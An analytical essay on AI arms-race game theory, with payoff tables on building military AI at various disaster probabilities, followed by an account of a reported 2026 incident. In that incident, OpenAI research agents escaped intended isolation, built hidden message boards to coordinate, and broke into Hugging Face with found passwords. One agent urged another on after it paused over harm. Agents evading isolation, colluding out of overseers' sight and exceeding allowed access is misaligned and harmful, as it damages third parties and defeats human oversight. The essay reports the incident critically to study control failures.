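If the rival refrains, building is worth 10 − 100*p*, compared with 0 for refraining, so the state should build if *p* is below 10%. If the rival builds, building is worth −2 − 200*p*, compared with −10 − 100*p* for refraining. Building then avoids a loss of 8 but adds 100*p* of expected damage, so the state should build only if *p* is below 8%.

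| Chance of disaster per builder | Neither builds | Only this state builds | Only the rival builds | Both build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −15 | −12 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 9% | 0 | 1 | −19 | −20 | The opposite of the rival's choice |
| 12% | 0 | −2 | −22 | −26 | Refrain, whatever the rival does |

At 5%, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by building, but if both build, each ends up with −12 instead of the 0 it would get if neither built. The argument from threats is right that a state acting alone should build, but both states would gain a great deal from an enforceable agreement not to.

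Between 8% and 10%, each state wants to build only if the other refrains. Each therefore has a reason to commit publicly and early, hoping the other will give way. Announcing a Manhattan Project could be one way to do this. If both governments announce one, neither may be willing to back down, and each would then get its worst outcome.

Above 10%, the rival's programme still makes the state less safe, but it is no longer a reason to build a second system, because that system would add more risk than it removed.

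These payoffs never produce the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, because the loss from being left behind is no larger than the gain from winning. If that loss were 30, the state would want to build in response to a rival's programme whenever *p* was below 28%, but it would still want to build alone only if *p* was below 10%. Between those figures, it should do whatever it expects its rival to do. Inspections would then be very valuable, because the state would have a reason to refrain if it expected its rival to refrain. A state that cares mainly about survival is more likely to be in this position than one that wants to dominate.

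The severity of the disaster matters just as much. If it were 1,000 instead of 100, the original limits of 8% and 10% would fall to 0.8% and 1%. Software that orders spare parts is unlikely to cause this kind of disaster, so the example doesn't apply to it.

None of the five documents estimates *p*, though Hegseth ranks delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, which implies that he thinks *p* is fairly small. Katzke and Futerman use a 10% chance of losing control in one example, but only to show how a government might reason. The government in the example considers losing to China just as bad as losing control, so it would build if it thought there was a 20% chance that China would otherwise do so. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse that choice.

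Hendrycks and colleagues are much more worried about one kind of project, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They think losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people start such a process at full speed. They fear competition could still lead officials to accept a risk of 10% or more. For comparison, they note that the physicist Arthur Compton wanted the chance of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere to be below three in a million.

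Governments can also change *p*, since careful testing should lower it and rushing is likely to raise it. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in January 2026 that the department now treated barriers to testing, data sharing and contracting as "operational risks". This could make AI safer if he meant that testers should get the equipment they need sooner, but if he meant that projects should skip tests that delay them, *p* would rise just as the department began relying on AI more.

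### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although nobody had told them to attack the company. The break-in shows that a country's own AI can do harm when it fails.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, when OpenAI was training new research models in closed environments. Many of the agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other. Some found a way to leave messages in a shared software store, and others began to answer. In early July their activity caused an outage. Engineers rebuilt the store, which deleted the messages, and restarted the company's hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had set up another message board.

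The tests required the agents to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. They searched for solutions on other companies' systems, found exposed passwords and used them to get into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The attack did not improve their scores, and most of the agents already had the hidden answers but wrongly believed they needed more to pass.

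One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An instruction not to do harm may therefore be a weak safeguard if agents accept goals from each other.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company isolated the main model responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training. Losing control of AI can therefore slow a developer down as well as harm other people.

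The incident partly supports the speed argument. OpenAI now wants safeguards that work as fast as its agents, and a monitor that automatically stops a test seems a good use of autonomy, since engineers can restart the test later. But people had plenty of time to notice the problem. An internal team saw some of the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

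The attack should not be used as an estimate of *p*, because it was one incident and no one knows how many similar tests pass without trouble. The damage was also tiny compared with the disaster in the example. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. The main model was an internal model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the tests ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

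The fact that safeguards were reduced is less reassuring for military AI, because an armed force that wanted agents to hack an enemy might also have to remove some protections and reward persistence. It could keep the agents on an isolated network, but OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated too. The incident does not show that military agents would behave in the same way, or that competition with China made OpenAI careless.

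The independent evidence is also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of what happened in May and June.

The delay in identifying the attacker also matters for a standoff based on sabotage. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI laboratory, officials in Beijing would have had several days to wonder whether the United States had begun to sabotage its rival.
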